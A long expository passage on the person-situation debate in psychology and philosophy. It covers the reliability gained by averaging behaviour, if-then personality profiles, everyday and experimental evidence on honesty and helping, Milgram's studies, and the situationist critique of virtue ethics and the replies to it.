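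Averaging also cannot create a general tendency where there is none, so it can test whether a trait exists. If *r* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of tests. Krahé describes a study in which Moskowitz observed children's dominance and dependency for eight weeks. Combining several kinds of dominant behaviour, such as giving commands, predicted the remaining kind better than any single behaviour did. Combining behaviours brought no such gain for dependency.

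### Averaging over time and averaging over situations

Epstein's own evidence came from four studies published in 1979, which Krahé summarises. In the first, people reported their emotions every day for about a month. For pleasant emotions, such as happiness and calm, the first day's reports correlated with the second day's at .36. Epstein then averaged each person's odd days and even days separately, and the two averages correlated at .88. The Spearman–Brown formula, with *r* = .36 and about fifteen days in each half, predicts .89. He found a similar increase when acquaintances recorded people's sociability and impulsiveness, and for objective measures ranging from heart rate to borrowing a pencil.

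When Epstein calculated how reliable each person's pleasant emotions were, the scores ranged from .13 to .95. So a group's reliability can be high even when some of its members' behaviour follows no steady pattern, or at least none that this kind of averaging can detect.

Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that Epstein had answered a different question. The dispute was about consistency across situations, whereas correlating odd days with even days measures stability over time, which nobody in the debate had seriously disputed. They added that the classic studies, including Hartshorne and May's, had already averaged over repeated observations and still found little consistency. In their own observations of college students, averaging over occasions considerably raised the measured stability of conscientious and friendly behaviour, but did not similarly raise its consistency across situations.

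An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20% of the variation in one cheating test comes from children's general honesty, 30% from each child's settled way of behaving in that kind of test, and 50% from chance. Giving the same test twice yields a correlation of .50, because general honesty and the settled habit both recur. Giving two different kinds of test yields .20, because only general honesty recurs. Now give each kind of test ten times and average the results. Chance shrinks to a tenth of its former size, so 55 parts of variation remain out of the original 100:

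- Two averages from the same kind of test correlate at 50/55, or .91.
- Averages from two different kinds of test correlate at 20/55, or .36.

Stability is now almost perfect, but consistency is still modest. Even with unlimited repetition, consistency could not exceed 20/50, or .40, because repeating a test preserves the habit specific to that test. Only averaging over different kinds of tests removes that habit.

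Epstein had listed averaging over situations as a separate procedure from averaging over time, and Rushton and his colleagues used it when they combined different tests into batteries. Mischel and Peake's objection therefore applies much more strongly to Epstein's daily records than to the reanalysis of the Inquiry. They also objected that averaging over situations removes the differences in how a person responds to each one. Anyone who wants to predict where a child will cheat needs to know those differences.

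The exchange became heated. Epstein called his reply *The stability of confusion* (1983), and several other psychologists joined in. Conley and, separately, Paunonen and Jackson later reanalysed Mischel and Peake's data and found substantially more consistency than Mischel and Peake had reported. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, pointed out that researchers can calculate either stability or consistency from single occasions or from averages, and that averages may reveal consistency that single occasions hide. They measured a wide range of feelings, thoughts and behaviours. Krahé reports that the responses that were most stable over time were also the most consistent across situations, although stability was generally somewhat higher. This counts against Mischel and Peake's most radical proposal, to stop looking for consistency across situations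 and study only stability.

Monson and his colleagues offered another explanation in 1982, arguing that batteries do well simply because a larger set of situations is more likely to contain one in which a trait predicts behaviour. They showed that once a set included one such situation, adding others did not raise the correlation with the trait. If they were right, researchers would learn more by finding out what makes behaviour in that situation predictable than by averaging it with the rest.

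Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concluded that both sides had been right. Traits predict poorly what a person will do at a given moment, but they predict well how she typically acts over a long period. The honesty tests support this conclusion, since a correlation of .20 between single tests implies that the next act is hard to predict but the average over many acts can be predicted well. Much of Hartshorne and May's case also holds, because conduct on one test is a weak predictor of conduct on another.

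But a long-run average only describes behaviour in the situations it includes. Most people's weeks are alike, so a person's average can stay the same from month to month without that person ever facing an unfamiliar temptation. The Inquiry's tests have a similar weakness. They consisted mostly of classroom work, so a child who never cheated on schoolwork but pocketed every coin she found would look honest.

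## Observations of people in daily life

The Character Education Inquiry relied on temptations that the researchers had designed. Other psychologists have recorded how people behave in ordinary life, as Theodore Newcomb did as early as the 1920s. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of such things as how much each boy talked at meals. Behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at only about .14 on average, lower than the .20 between honesty tests. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left personality research for social psychology.

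### Children's profiles at a summer camp

Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright looked for if–then profiles at a residential camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. They first had to decide what counted as a situation. Earlier researchers had used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking. But a boy may be both teased and praised in one woodworking session, and his behaviour at woodworking does little to predict his behaviour elsewhere. So the team asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Children and staff repeatedly distinguished between pleasant and unpleasant encounters, and between encounters with adults and with other children.

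The researchers then chose five situations that observers could recognise as they happened. Three were unpleasant: a peer teased or threatened the child, an adult warned him, or an adult excluded him from an activity for a while. The other two were a friendly approach from a peer and praise from an adult. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how he responded each time.

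Mischel and Shoda (1995) explain in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* how the team turned these records into profiles. They expressed each child's rate of a behavior, such as verbal aggression, in standard deviations above or below the camp's average for that situation. Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, and this step removes that shared difference, so the profile shows where the child was more or less aggressive than other children. The team drew two profiles for each child from separate sets of encounters and correlated them across the five situations.

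If children differed only in their general level of aggression, plus chance, the rises and falls in the two profiles would be unrelated and the correlation between them would average zero. It averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but slightly less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. Another reacted most aggressively to friendly approaches and was not especially aggressive when warned.

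Stable profiles also limit how consistent people can be across situations. In the invented example of the cheating tests, 20% of the variation came from general honesty, 30% from each child's settled way of behaving in one kind of test, and 50% from chance. General honesty raises or lowers a child's whole profile without changing its shape, so the stability of the shape depends only on the other two parts. That stability would be 30/80, or .38, for profiles made from single tests, and 30/35, or .86, if each point averaged ten tests. The same 30% capped consistency at .40. If it were larger, profiles would be more stable and the ceiling on consistency would be lower.

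The camp evidence is strongest for aggression and compliance, and weakest for prosocial talk, the behaviour closest to virtue. The correlation for prosocial talk over the three unpleasant situations was .20, too low to rule out chance. None of the figures concerns honesty. They come from six weeks at one camp, with children whose behaviour had already caused trouble, so the profiles might look different at home or a year later.

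Profiles may help explain why people are so sure that their friends have consistent characters. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of how conscientious 63 college students were in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their profiles were much more stable, with correlations near .5 rather than near zero. When people call a friend reliable, they may mean that they know in which situations he is reliable. The idea is plausible, but it rests on one fairly small study whose main results Mischel already knew before the reanalysis.

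### How a situation leads to behaviour

To explain what produces a profile, Mischel and Shoda proposed a model of personality as a network of five kinds of mental unit: ways of interpreting events, beliefs and expectations, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans for action. Features of a situation activate some of these units, which then activate or suppress others through connections that differ from person to person. This process ends in behaviour, which may then change the situation.

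In one example, a patient waiting for medical test results notices something that she takes as a threat to her health and becomes anxious, which makes her look for further signs of danger. She comes to believe that she cannot control the outcome and expects the worst. Both the belief and the anxiety then trigger defensive behaviour. Another patient in the same waiting room might never notice the first sign.

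Under the model, two pupils could cheat equally often for different reasons. When the teacher leaves the room, one girl thinks of the marks she could gain, while the other sees her friends copying and doesn't want to be left out. If the teacher moved both girls away from their friends, perhaps only the second would stop cheating.

To check that such a network could produce stable profiles, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people who differed only in their connections, and exposed each to 15 situations. Each person's profiles correlated at .66 on average over repeated exposures, though this figure depends on how much randomness the researchers built in. The more informative result is that the simulated people also differed in their average level of behaviour, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition. So a stable average does not prove that a person has a single inner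 trait, much as Thomson's many small abilities could produce what looks like general intelligence.

The psychologist John Johnson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that the model merely "re-label[s] common sense concepts with jargon". The Encyclopedia also notes that the model is compatible with either global or local traits, although some philosophers have used it to defend virtue ethics. A network of beliefs and goals could make a child honest nearly everywhere or only in arithmetic, and the only way to find out which is to observe the child.

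### Variation from hour to hour

Few researchers can watch each person for 167 hours. In experience sampling, people instead report on themselves at intervals during the day. Diener and Larsen used this method to collect reports of feelings from 42 people, on 3,512 occasions in total. They found that people who were more consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across others, so some people may be generally more consistent than others.

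William Fleeson asked people to carry handheld computers for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rated from 1 to 7 how well each of five broad traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, described their current behaviour. Fleeson examined the full spread of each person's ratings, known as a density distribution. A typical person's behaviour varied widely from one occasion to the next, but their average ratings were highly stable.

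Suppose that one colleague's friendliness averages 5 on this scale and another's averages 4, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick a random moment from each colleague's week, the one with the lower average will be friendlier 24% of the time. If we instead average fifty random moments for each, that colleague will almost never score higher. Similarly, Fleeson and a colleague found that people's general descriptions of themselves on personality questionnaires correlated at .38 to .53 with their averages over many reports for the five broad traits, but only at .18 to .37 with single reports.

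### Moral behaviour in people's own reports

Fleeson and colleagues extended the method to moral behaviour in two studies published in 2015, which together collected 4,075 reports. Among other things, they asked people whether they had tried to make someone believe something they knew to be false. The researchers found that moral behaviour was consistent over many occasions, in several senses, and concluded that personality substantially influences moral life. Some of this consistency is probably stability over time rather than across situations, since most people spend the week with the same family and colleagues.

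Conduct may also vary with what happened earlier in the day. *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, 2014) found evidence of moral contagion, in which people who benefit from a good deed later do one themselves, and of moral licensing, in which people who have done a good deed then allow themselves a bad one. Licensing would make someone look inconsistent from morning to afternoon even if her average conduct over a month stayed the same.

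Six studies published in 2025, with 2,797 participants, focused on truthful communication, defined as expressing one's beliefs accurately and faithfully. By this definition, a person who sincerely repeats a falsehood is still truthful. In one study, participants reviewed a day episode by episode and reported being completely honest in 81% of 3,365 episodes. Differences in honesty between people are hard to detect when nearly everyone reports near-perfect honesty. Scores on a questionnaire about general truthfulness correlated at only .23 with average reported honesty over the day.

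Two of the other studies used the same six questions about momentary truthfulness, but produced very different splits between persons and situations:

| | Situations chosen by the researchers | Situations from daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 | 181 |
| What they reported on | Remembered occasions when they had a given goal, such as avoiding blame or delivering bad news | Their recent conversations, twice a day for three weeks |
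| Variation between people | 9.6% | 52% |
| Variation within the same person | 90.4% | 48% |

The share of variation between people is the correlation we would expect between two randomly chosen reports from the same person. It was .52 in daily life and about .10 for the assigned goals. A fifth of the variation in the assigned-goal reports came from the goals themselves. For example, people were generally less truthful when avoiding blame than when explaining instructions. If we set that fifth aside, the correlation rises to .12. Both figures for the assigned goals are even lower than the average correlation between Hartshorne and May's tests.

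The 52% could be cited as evidence that character matters, and the 90% as evidence that situations do. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. The daily reports cover situations that people usually meet and have partly chosen, since a person who dislikes lying may avoid jobs that require it. The assigned goals put everyone through a similar range of temptations, which is closer to a test of consistency across situations. But the participants had to remember suitable occasions, and may have remembered the more striking ones.

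Self-report is an awkward way to study honesty, because someone who misleads her colleagues may also mislead researchers. Some people may also rate themselves generously every time, which would create stable differences between people whatever they did. This probably does not explain the whole 52%, because generous raters should have stood out just as clearly when the researchers assigned the goals. Habit could be a bigger problem in the daily reports, because after two weeks of the same questions a participant may start to give her usual answers without much thought.

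### What recordings and acquaintances add

Researchers can avoid relying on self-report by listening to people. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, had 186 people wear a small recorder that switched on for 30 to 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Participants knew that the researchers would code their daily behaviour, but nobody specifically mentioned moral behaviour. Three coders listened to each recording in which the wearer spoke and noted which of 14 behaviours it contained, such as apologising, showing gratitude, bragging and blaming.

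Differences between people in moral behaviour were about as stable as differences in their use of articles, prepositions and other morally neutral words, which the researchers used as a benchmark. Few people adjust their use of such words to make a good impression. The recordings are useful evidence because they do not depend on people's opinions of themselves. However, the same assistants coded both weekends for anyone recorded twice, so an early impression of someone as warm or rude could have influenced the later coding. Coders also agreed much more about affection than about sarcasm or pessimism. The recordings also miss silent misconduct, such as cheating on a test.

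Friends and relatives have seen far more of a person than a weekend of short recordings captures. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues had 173 people rate themselves and had 493 informants, including friends, relatives and coworkers, rate them too. For overall moral character, self-ratings correlated with an informant's ratings at .36, and two informants' ratings of the same person correlated at .24. Informants agreed most about temperance (.35) and least about honesty (.09). A correlation of .09 means that two sets of acquaintances would agree on which of two people was more honest only 53% of the time.

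Agreement between informants is evidence of consistency if they know the person from different settings. When a sister and a coworker both call someone fair, that person has probably been fair at home and at work. Liking for the person does not seem to explain the agreement, since the correlations hardly changed when Helzer and colleagues controlled for it. They also argued that if people had talked their friends into a flattering view, agreement should have been highest for the most desirable qualities, but it tended to be lower. It is harder to rule out that informants had compared notes, since participants nominated them and some may have known one another. Agreement was .36 for people from the local community but only .08 for students.

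The low agreement about honesty could mean that people are honest with some acquaintances and dishonest with others, or that acquaintances have too little evidence to judge, because successful lies go unnoticed. Informants agreed less about qualities that were harder to observe, which gives the second explanation some support.

### Honesty questionnaires and private cheating

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies*, reanalysed 16 studies in which people could lie for money, in nearly all of them without anyone being able to catch them. In a typical study, participants rolled a die in private and won €5 if they reported a particular number. An experimenter cannot tell whether any one winner lied, but can estimate how many did. Suppose that a proportion *d* of participants will claim the prize whatever they roll, and that the others win honestly with probability *p*. The proportion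 who claim the prize is then

*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

In one study, the chance of an honest win was 25%, but 50% of participants claimed the prize, so about a third were prepared to lie (*d* = (.50 − .25)/.75). Across all 16 studies, the estimated share prepared to lie was 26%.

The participants had also answered a questionnaire about Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Among people one standard deviation below the average on this trait, an estimated 38% were prepared to lie, compared with 15% of those one standard deviation above it. The link was no weaker when at least two weeks separated the questionnaire from the game, so people were probably not just acting in line with answers they remembered. The questions about modesty predicted lying about as well as those about fairness, even though some of the fairness questions come close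 to asking about cheating, such as one about stealing a million dollars with no chance of getting caught.

These results show that people's general descriptions of their own character help predict what they do in private, where acquaintances are least able to judge them. The descriptions are much less useful for judging an individual, since most low scorers would not have lied either. The results also do not directly test consistency across situations, because nearly everyone played only once. The researchers could not check whether those who lied about a die would also cheat in an exam or keep a dime. Checking this would require giving the same people several different temptations, as Hartshorne and May did, and using tasks that reveal more about each person than a single roll can.

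The sums were also small. Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which the proportion of liars stayed about the same when the prize was much larger, so the findings may not depend on the €5. But only the experimenter loses money in these games, and that money was set aside for prizes. A person who lies to save her job or her marriage has more to gain and usually deceives someone she knows. Three weeks of reports on ordinary conversations would contain few such lies.

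## Experiments on situational pressure and the dispute over virtue ethics

Daily life includes few emergencies or strong temptations, so records of it provide little evidence of how people behave under pressure. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have created such pressure in experiments. Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the results to argue that most people lack virtues such as compassion and honesty, at least as moral philosophers usually describe them. They were criticising virtue ethics, the family of moral theories centred on good character, especially versions that follow Aristotle.

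### The experiments behind the dispute

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) begins with an experiment that Isen and Levin published in 1972. They left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers but not others. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

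In the "lady in distress" experiment of 1969, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room, as if a bookshelf had fallen on her. Some participants were alone, and others were with a stranger who did nothing. A few years later, Darley and Batson studied students at Princeton Theological Seminary who were on their way to give a talk and passed a man who seemed ill. Some of them were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured traveller, but this made no significant difference to whether they stopped. Students who were in a hurry were less likely to stop.

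*As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2012) adds a study in which a man who seemed injured dropped some books, sometimes near a running lawnmower. The table gives the percentage of people who helped in each experiment.

| Experiment | More helpful condition | Less helpful condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped papers | Found a dime: 88% | Found no dime: 4% |
| Lady in distress | Alone: 70% | With a passive stranger: 7% |
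| Seminary students | Not in a hurry: 63% | In a hurry: 10% |
| Dropped books | Normal noise: 80% | Lawnmower nearby: 15% |

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments measured people's willingness to harm rather than help. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer on a test, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, and the man was working with Milgram. In the fifth version, the man was screaming and demanding his release by 270 volts, but 80% of participants went at least that far, and 65% went to the maximum of 450 volts. *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* (Kristjánsson, 2008) reports that only 2.5% went to the end when the experimenter did not press them to continue. When Milgram asked other people what they would do, none expected to go beyond 300 volts, and they thought that at most 1% or 2% of people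 would give the maximum.

Some of these results are better supported than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes replication problems with the dime study, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. The 4% figure also represents a single caller. According to Kristjánsson, nobody had repeated the seminary study as of 2008. Critics of Milgram have mostly questioned what his results mean.

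Real emergencies may differ from a crash behind a laboratory wall. In 2019, Philpot and colleagues analysed 219 street-camera recordings of aggressive behaviour in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents. This does not contradict the laboratory result. On average, 16.29 bystanders were present and 3.76 of them, or about 23%, intervened. Even if each of sixteen bystanders had only a 7% chance of intervening, and all decided independently, at least one would do so 69% of the time (1 − .93¹⁶). The recordings show that a victim in a crowd usually gets help, but not whether any one bystander would have been more likely to help if alone.

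Markowitz and Levine (2021), in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, studied person and situation together in cheating. They gave 114 students four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, and told them they could earn 25 cents for each grid they solved. Some students shredded their worksheets before reporting a score, so they could lie without being caught, while the rest handed theirs in. Students who used the shredder claimed 2.65 solutions on average. The others claimed 2.30 but had solved 1.80, so honest mistakes may explain much of the gap between 2.65 and 1.80. The difference between the two groups' claims was small enough to be chance.

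Students with lower scores for Honesty-Humility, the trait that predicted private lying in Heck and colleagues' reanalysis, reported more solutions. Cheating does not seem to explain this link, because the correlation was stronger among students who handed in their worksheets (−.40, for grids they had really solved) than among those who could cheat safely (−.10). Markowitz and Levine also reanalysed data from 5,757 people in many laboratories. Those with an opportunity to cheat claimed 0.18 more solutions on average, and the increase was not reliably larger for people low in Honesty-Humility. Their study is therefore decent evidence for a small effect of opportunity but weak evidence for an effect of character, for which Heck and colleagues' results remain the better evidence.

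### Averages and rankings

The fall from 88% to 4% in the dime experiment, like the jump in cheating among May's Manhattan pupils, does not by itself reveal anything about rank-order consistency. Isen and Levin observed each caller only once, either with a dime or without. Imagine instead that 100 people had faced both situations. The same percentages could have come about in very different ways:

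| Number of people who would help | Ranking kept | Ranking scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| With or without a dime | 4 | 0 |
| Only with a dime | 84 | 88 |
| Only without a dime | 0 | 4 |
| In neither case | 12 | 8 |

In the first column, people differ in how much encouragement they need, and their order from most to least helpful never changes. The four most helpful people help with or without a dime, most of the others help only if they find one, and twelve don't help either way. In the second column, the only people who help without a dime are people who would not help with one. The dime raises the average rate of helping by the same amount in both columns.

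Even a correlation could mislead here. It is −.55 for the second column but only .08 for the first, although nobody's rank changes in the first. With yes-or-no results, two tests cannot correlate strongly if nearly everyone passes one and nearly everyone fails the other. A psychologist who calculated .08 from such data and concluded that helpfulness was not a general trait would be mistaken.

But averages can put an upper limit on how many people are reliable. If only 4% of people help when they find no dime, then at most 4% would help both with and without one, however people rank relative to each other. Doris's definition of a global trait requires reliably good behaviour, and someone can be more helpful than her neighbours without being reliably helpful. So the experiments can count against the claim that most people are compassionate without showing that people are all alike.

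Vranas (2009), in *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, also argues from averages. Vranas calls people "fragmented" if they would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others. Most participants obeyed Milgram, and most failed to help a person who pretended to have an epileptic seizure. In other experiments, though, most tried to stop a staged theft or rape, or risked electrocution to help a man who seemed to have had a severe shock. If 65% of people would obey Milgram to the end and 90% would help the man, at least 55% would do both. If only 60% would help him, the guaranteed overlap falls to 25%. The conclusion that most people are fragmented therefore requires very large majorities, or experiments that test the same people in both kinds of situation.

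Vranas also argues that we are almost never justified in judging anyone to be good, bad or in between, because a person's behaviour in a few situations tells us so little about their behaviour in others. Vranas cites low correlations, including an average of .19 between college students' punctuality on different occasions, such as classes, breakfast and church. But weak evidence adds up over many observations, as it does in a long battery of honesty tests. Vranas's stronger point is that we usually observe even our closest friends in only a few recurring kinds of situation.

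### The argument against global traits

In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris divides the view he rejects, which he calls globalism, into three theses. The first two are that people's traits are consistent across situations and stable over time, the two requirements for a global trait. The third, evaluative integration, is that people with one good trait are more likely to have other good traits, and likewise for bad ones. Doris accepts a version of the stability thesis and rejects the other two.

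Evaluative integration resembles an old doctrine, the unity of the virtues, but is weaker. Aristotle held that anyone who has one virtue of character has them all, because each virtue requires good judgement about matters that belong to the others. A soldier, for example, cannot know whether to fight to the death without knowing whether the cause is just. The doctrine still sounds implausible, since we can easily imagine someone brave but intemperate.

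The philosopher Neera Badhwar limits the doctrine to one area of life at a time, so an admirable public servant may still be an unfaithful husband. Doris doubts even this limited version, noting that a queen who says "Let them eat cake" is not lying but is not being compassionate either. The thesis of evaluative integration requires only that good traits tend to occur together. Maller's common factor, which linked honesty with altruism, self-control and persistence in the 1920s tests, gives this thesis modest support.

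The argument that Harman and Doris made against global traits runs as follows:

1. If most people had global traits such as compassion, most would behave compassionately across widely differing situations that call for it.
2. Researchers who observe people systematically do not find this.
3. So most people do not have such traits. At best they have local ones.

The first premise, as Doris states it, requires only that a person with a trait show it with a probability well above chance. To support the second, Doris cited the low correlations between the 1920s honesty tests, but he and Harman relied mainly on the helping experiments. Psychologists had studied helping far more than other moral behaviour, and Harman and Doris expected research on other virtues to produce similar results.

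People already knew that circumstances affect behaviour, but Harman and Doris emphasised how trivial those circumstances could be. They argued that a compassionate person's willingness to help should not depend on finding a dime, and that she should stop giving shocks when she hears screams. They also argued that much consistent behaviour looks like character only because people keep encountering the same few situations.

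The conclusion is about most people, and Doris allows that a few may be truly virtuous. Harman went further, suggesting that there may be "no such thing as character" and, in a passage that Croom quotes, that "We need to abandon all talk of virtue and character." According to the abstract of Harman's 1999 article on PhilArchive, ordinary moral thought often commits what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, in which people overlook the situation and confidently explain behaviour by character. *A Response to Harman* recounts that he also blamed confirmation bias, the habit of taking almost any evidence as support for what one already believes. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt that the error is as pervasive in everyday judgement as it is in some experiments.

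Besides recommending virtue, Aristotelians tend to assume that virtues explain some of what people do and that a good upbringing can produce them. If few people have virtues, those assumptions are doubtful. Doris does not conclude that Aristotle's moral ideal is false, because evidence about behavior cannot by itself settle how people should act.

### Whether the experiments test character

Many critics reply that the experiments are poor tests of virtue. Failing to pick up a stranger's papers is a minor lapse that a kind person might commit when distracted. Milgram's participants had no time to prepare, faced constant pressure, and increased the voltage in steps so small that none was an obvious place to stop. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver concluded that the obedience experiments revealed two specific weaknesses, deference to confident experts and fear of embarrassment.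 On this view, most people have trouble standing up to an authority, but this does not show that they lack compassion in general.

Doris and Stich answer that there are hundreds, if not thousands, of relevant studies, and that criticism of one or two cannot settle the matter. They also accept that a single striking experiment in their favour proves little. This is fair, but a long list of studies is less convincing if researchers chose the situations because they expected people to fail. Average behaviour would look much better in a different selection that included the staged thefts and the electrocuted man. But that would not show that people behave consistently, because Doris would predict a mixture of admirable and deplorable behaviour.

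Other critics suggest that virtues were in conflict. Perhaps Milgram's participants were compassionate but also cooperative and respectful of authority, and perhaps the hurried seminarians cared about being punctual. This may well describe how they felt, but it is a weak defence of Aristotelian virtue, because Aristotle held that practical wisdom resolves such conflicts. A wise person would not put finishing an experiment above a man's screams, and even Kristjánsson, who defends Aristotle, grants that the participants took their cooperativeness too far. There is also no obvious virtue that would lead a caller to leave the papers on the ground unless he had just found a dime.

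Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the data for the sake of argument but denies that they measure character traits. Sreenivasan objects that the experiments include behaviour only marginally relevant to a trait, and that they do not account for virtue being a matter of responding as one should or for how participants understood the situation. The last objection applies well to the honesty tests on schoolchildren. The psychologist William Damon suspected that some pupils saw these tests as a matter of loyalty and helping friends, if they saw them as moral tests at all, so those pupils may have been consistent by their own standards.

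But if only a person's own view counts, almost anyone can be consistent. An embezzler who always believes that the company owes him the money would never count as dishonest. Doris similarly objects that when psychologists play down behaviour in assessing personality, nobody can test their claims. He looks instead at situations whose relevance to a trait is uncontroversial. Sreenivasan's complaint suggests also limiting the comparison to situations that the participant regards as a chance to be dishonest. A child who cheats in one such situation and not in another would be inconsistent on anyone's account.

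### The reply that virtue is rare

Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that he never expected most people to be virtuous. He wrote that most people "obey fear, not shame", and he distinguished several levels of moral development. An incontinent person knows what is right but gives in to temptation. A continent person does what is right but has to overcome a contrary desire, and a fully virtuous person no longer has that desire. Aristotle placed most people between the incontinent and the continent, so he would hardly have been surprised that most of Milgram's subjects gave way to the experimenter.

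Kristjánsson even finds the experiments encouraging, because he thinks they tend to show that 20–30% of people have robustly virtuous traits. That infers too much from one good act. If 30% of people behaved well in each of three experiments, the share who behaved well in all three would be 2.7% if their behaviour in each were unrelated to their behaviour in the others, and 30% if the same people did well every time. We cannot tell from the classic experiments which figure is closer to the truth, because each used different participants. The results for hurried seminarians and for callers without a dime also suggest that 20–30% is too high, unless those tests had nothing to do with virtue.

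Doris concedes that the rarity of virtue would explain the data, but thinks this reply makes virtue ethics much less appealing. Aristotle said he was studying virtue in order to become good, and his followers have usually described a character that a person with the right upbringing could at least approach. If almost nobody can, it is unclear what the theory contributes to moral education. Doris and Stich add that the evidence is compatible with virtue being psychologically impossible, so its defenders need to provide some evidence that it is possible.

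Doris and Stich also object to the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's view that an action is fully morally motivated only if it comes from a settled good character. On her view, if such characters are extremely rare, so are fully morally motivated actions. Yet Oskar Schindler, a war profiteer and philanderer, rescued large numbers of Jews from the Nazis, and Doris and Stich see no reason to deny that he acted from moral motives.

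Kristjánsson answers that ideals can guide people who never fully attain them. Aristotle thought that young people should feel emulation, a distress at lacking admirable qualities that others have and that they could acquire themselves. Rare virtue can therefore be useful in principle, but Doris and Stich knew of little systematic evidence that thinking about admirable people improves anyone's conduct.

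### Acting for the right reasons

Rachana Kamtekar and Julia Annas argue that Harman and Doris attacked the wrong idea of character. For Kamtekar, a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act well, and it depends on practical wisdom. Someone who acts differently in two situations may still have consistent values and goals. Annas likewise holds that exercising a virtue involves reasoning, unlike acting from unthinking habit. A generous woman might lend money to one brother but refuse another who gambles, and an observer who only counted loans would call her inconsistent.

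Kristjánsson imagines ten people at a bus stop when a distressed girl asks for 80p to get home. Five give her money, but only two of them are generous in Aristotle's sense. Of the other three, one waits for an audience before giving, one hands over £50 that he can't afford, and one feels no compassion but follows a principle. The five who refuse also differ. One never gives to anybody, another might have given if he had not had a bad day at work, and a third wants his last pound for a slot machine. The man who never gives has a settled character, though not a good one. A researcher who recorded only whether each person gave her money would miss these differences in character and motive.

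Doris answers that it would be a strange compliment to call someone's moral perceptions admirable but their behaviour only average, and that perception may depend on the situation as much as action does. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students had failed to help because haste kept them from noticing that the man needed it. In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, Badhwar considers a broader challenge, that even when people do the right thing, they often do it for the wrong reason, or for no reason, without realising it. She replies that this would be a problem for nearly every ethical theory, and that Aristotelian theories can deal with it best because they fit their requirements to human nature.

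Kristjánsson thinks that feelings are steadier than acts, and notes that many of Milgram's participants showed severe strain and later felt regret. Their distress is good evidence that they cared about the man they thought they were shocking. But as Kristjánsson acknowledges, Aristotle also judged people by what they do, and compared them to athletes, who win prizes by competing and not by being strong. Full virtue requires both the right act and the right reason. Unless doing nothing was the right response to the woman's scream, no more than 7% of the people sitting with a passive stranger can have acted virtuously. The true figure may be lower, since some may have helped to look good. Considering people's reasons therefore defends virtue ethics against critics who only count acts, but it also makes virtue harder to find.

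Researchers could do more to study reasons directly. Kamtekar suggests finding out what participants had in mind when they decided. Other proposals include asking friends, measuring stress hormones in saliva, and following people over a long period in varied circumstances, which Kristjánsson considers most important.

### Broad traits that fall short of virtue

Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell looked for psychological support for the Aristotelian idea of character in Mischel and Shoda's model, which explains if–then profiles by connections between beliefs, feelings and goals. On this approach, a trait is a cluster of connected mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a fear of rats, which may combine a belief that rats carry disease with a desire to stay healthy. The same cluster can make a person run away in places as different as an office, a poolside and a bedroom. Compassion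 could work similarly. A woman might notice distress and want to relieve it wherever she was, but comfort one friend and leave another alone because she knew what each preferred.

This explains how one global trait could produce different acts. But the model fits local traits equally well, and a global trait need not be good. A pupil's cluster could just as easily connect the teacher's absence with the prospect of an easy mark. Harman and Doris could accept most of the model and keep their conclusion.

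Christian Miller agrees with them that most people lack the virtues, but disagrees that most have only local traits. He proposes that most of us have mixed traits, which are global but combine good dispositions with bad ones. For example, a man might be ready to help anyone in need but hold back whenever helping could make him look foolish. He would rush to help the woman next door if he were alone, but stay in his chair if a stranger with him ignored her scream. Because the trait is global, he would behave similarly in a shop or at work.

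A follower of Doris, who holds that most traits are local, would expect to learn little about what a man would do in a shop from knowing that he held back in the laboratory. If Miller is right, people who are unusually afraid of embarrassment should hold back more than others in both places. Researchers could find out by testing the same people in several settings, each time with and without a passive stranger, but not by comparing one group that found dimes with another that did not.

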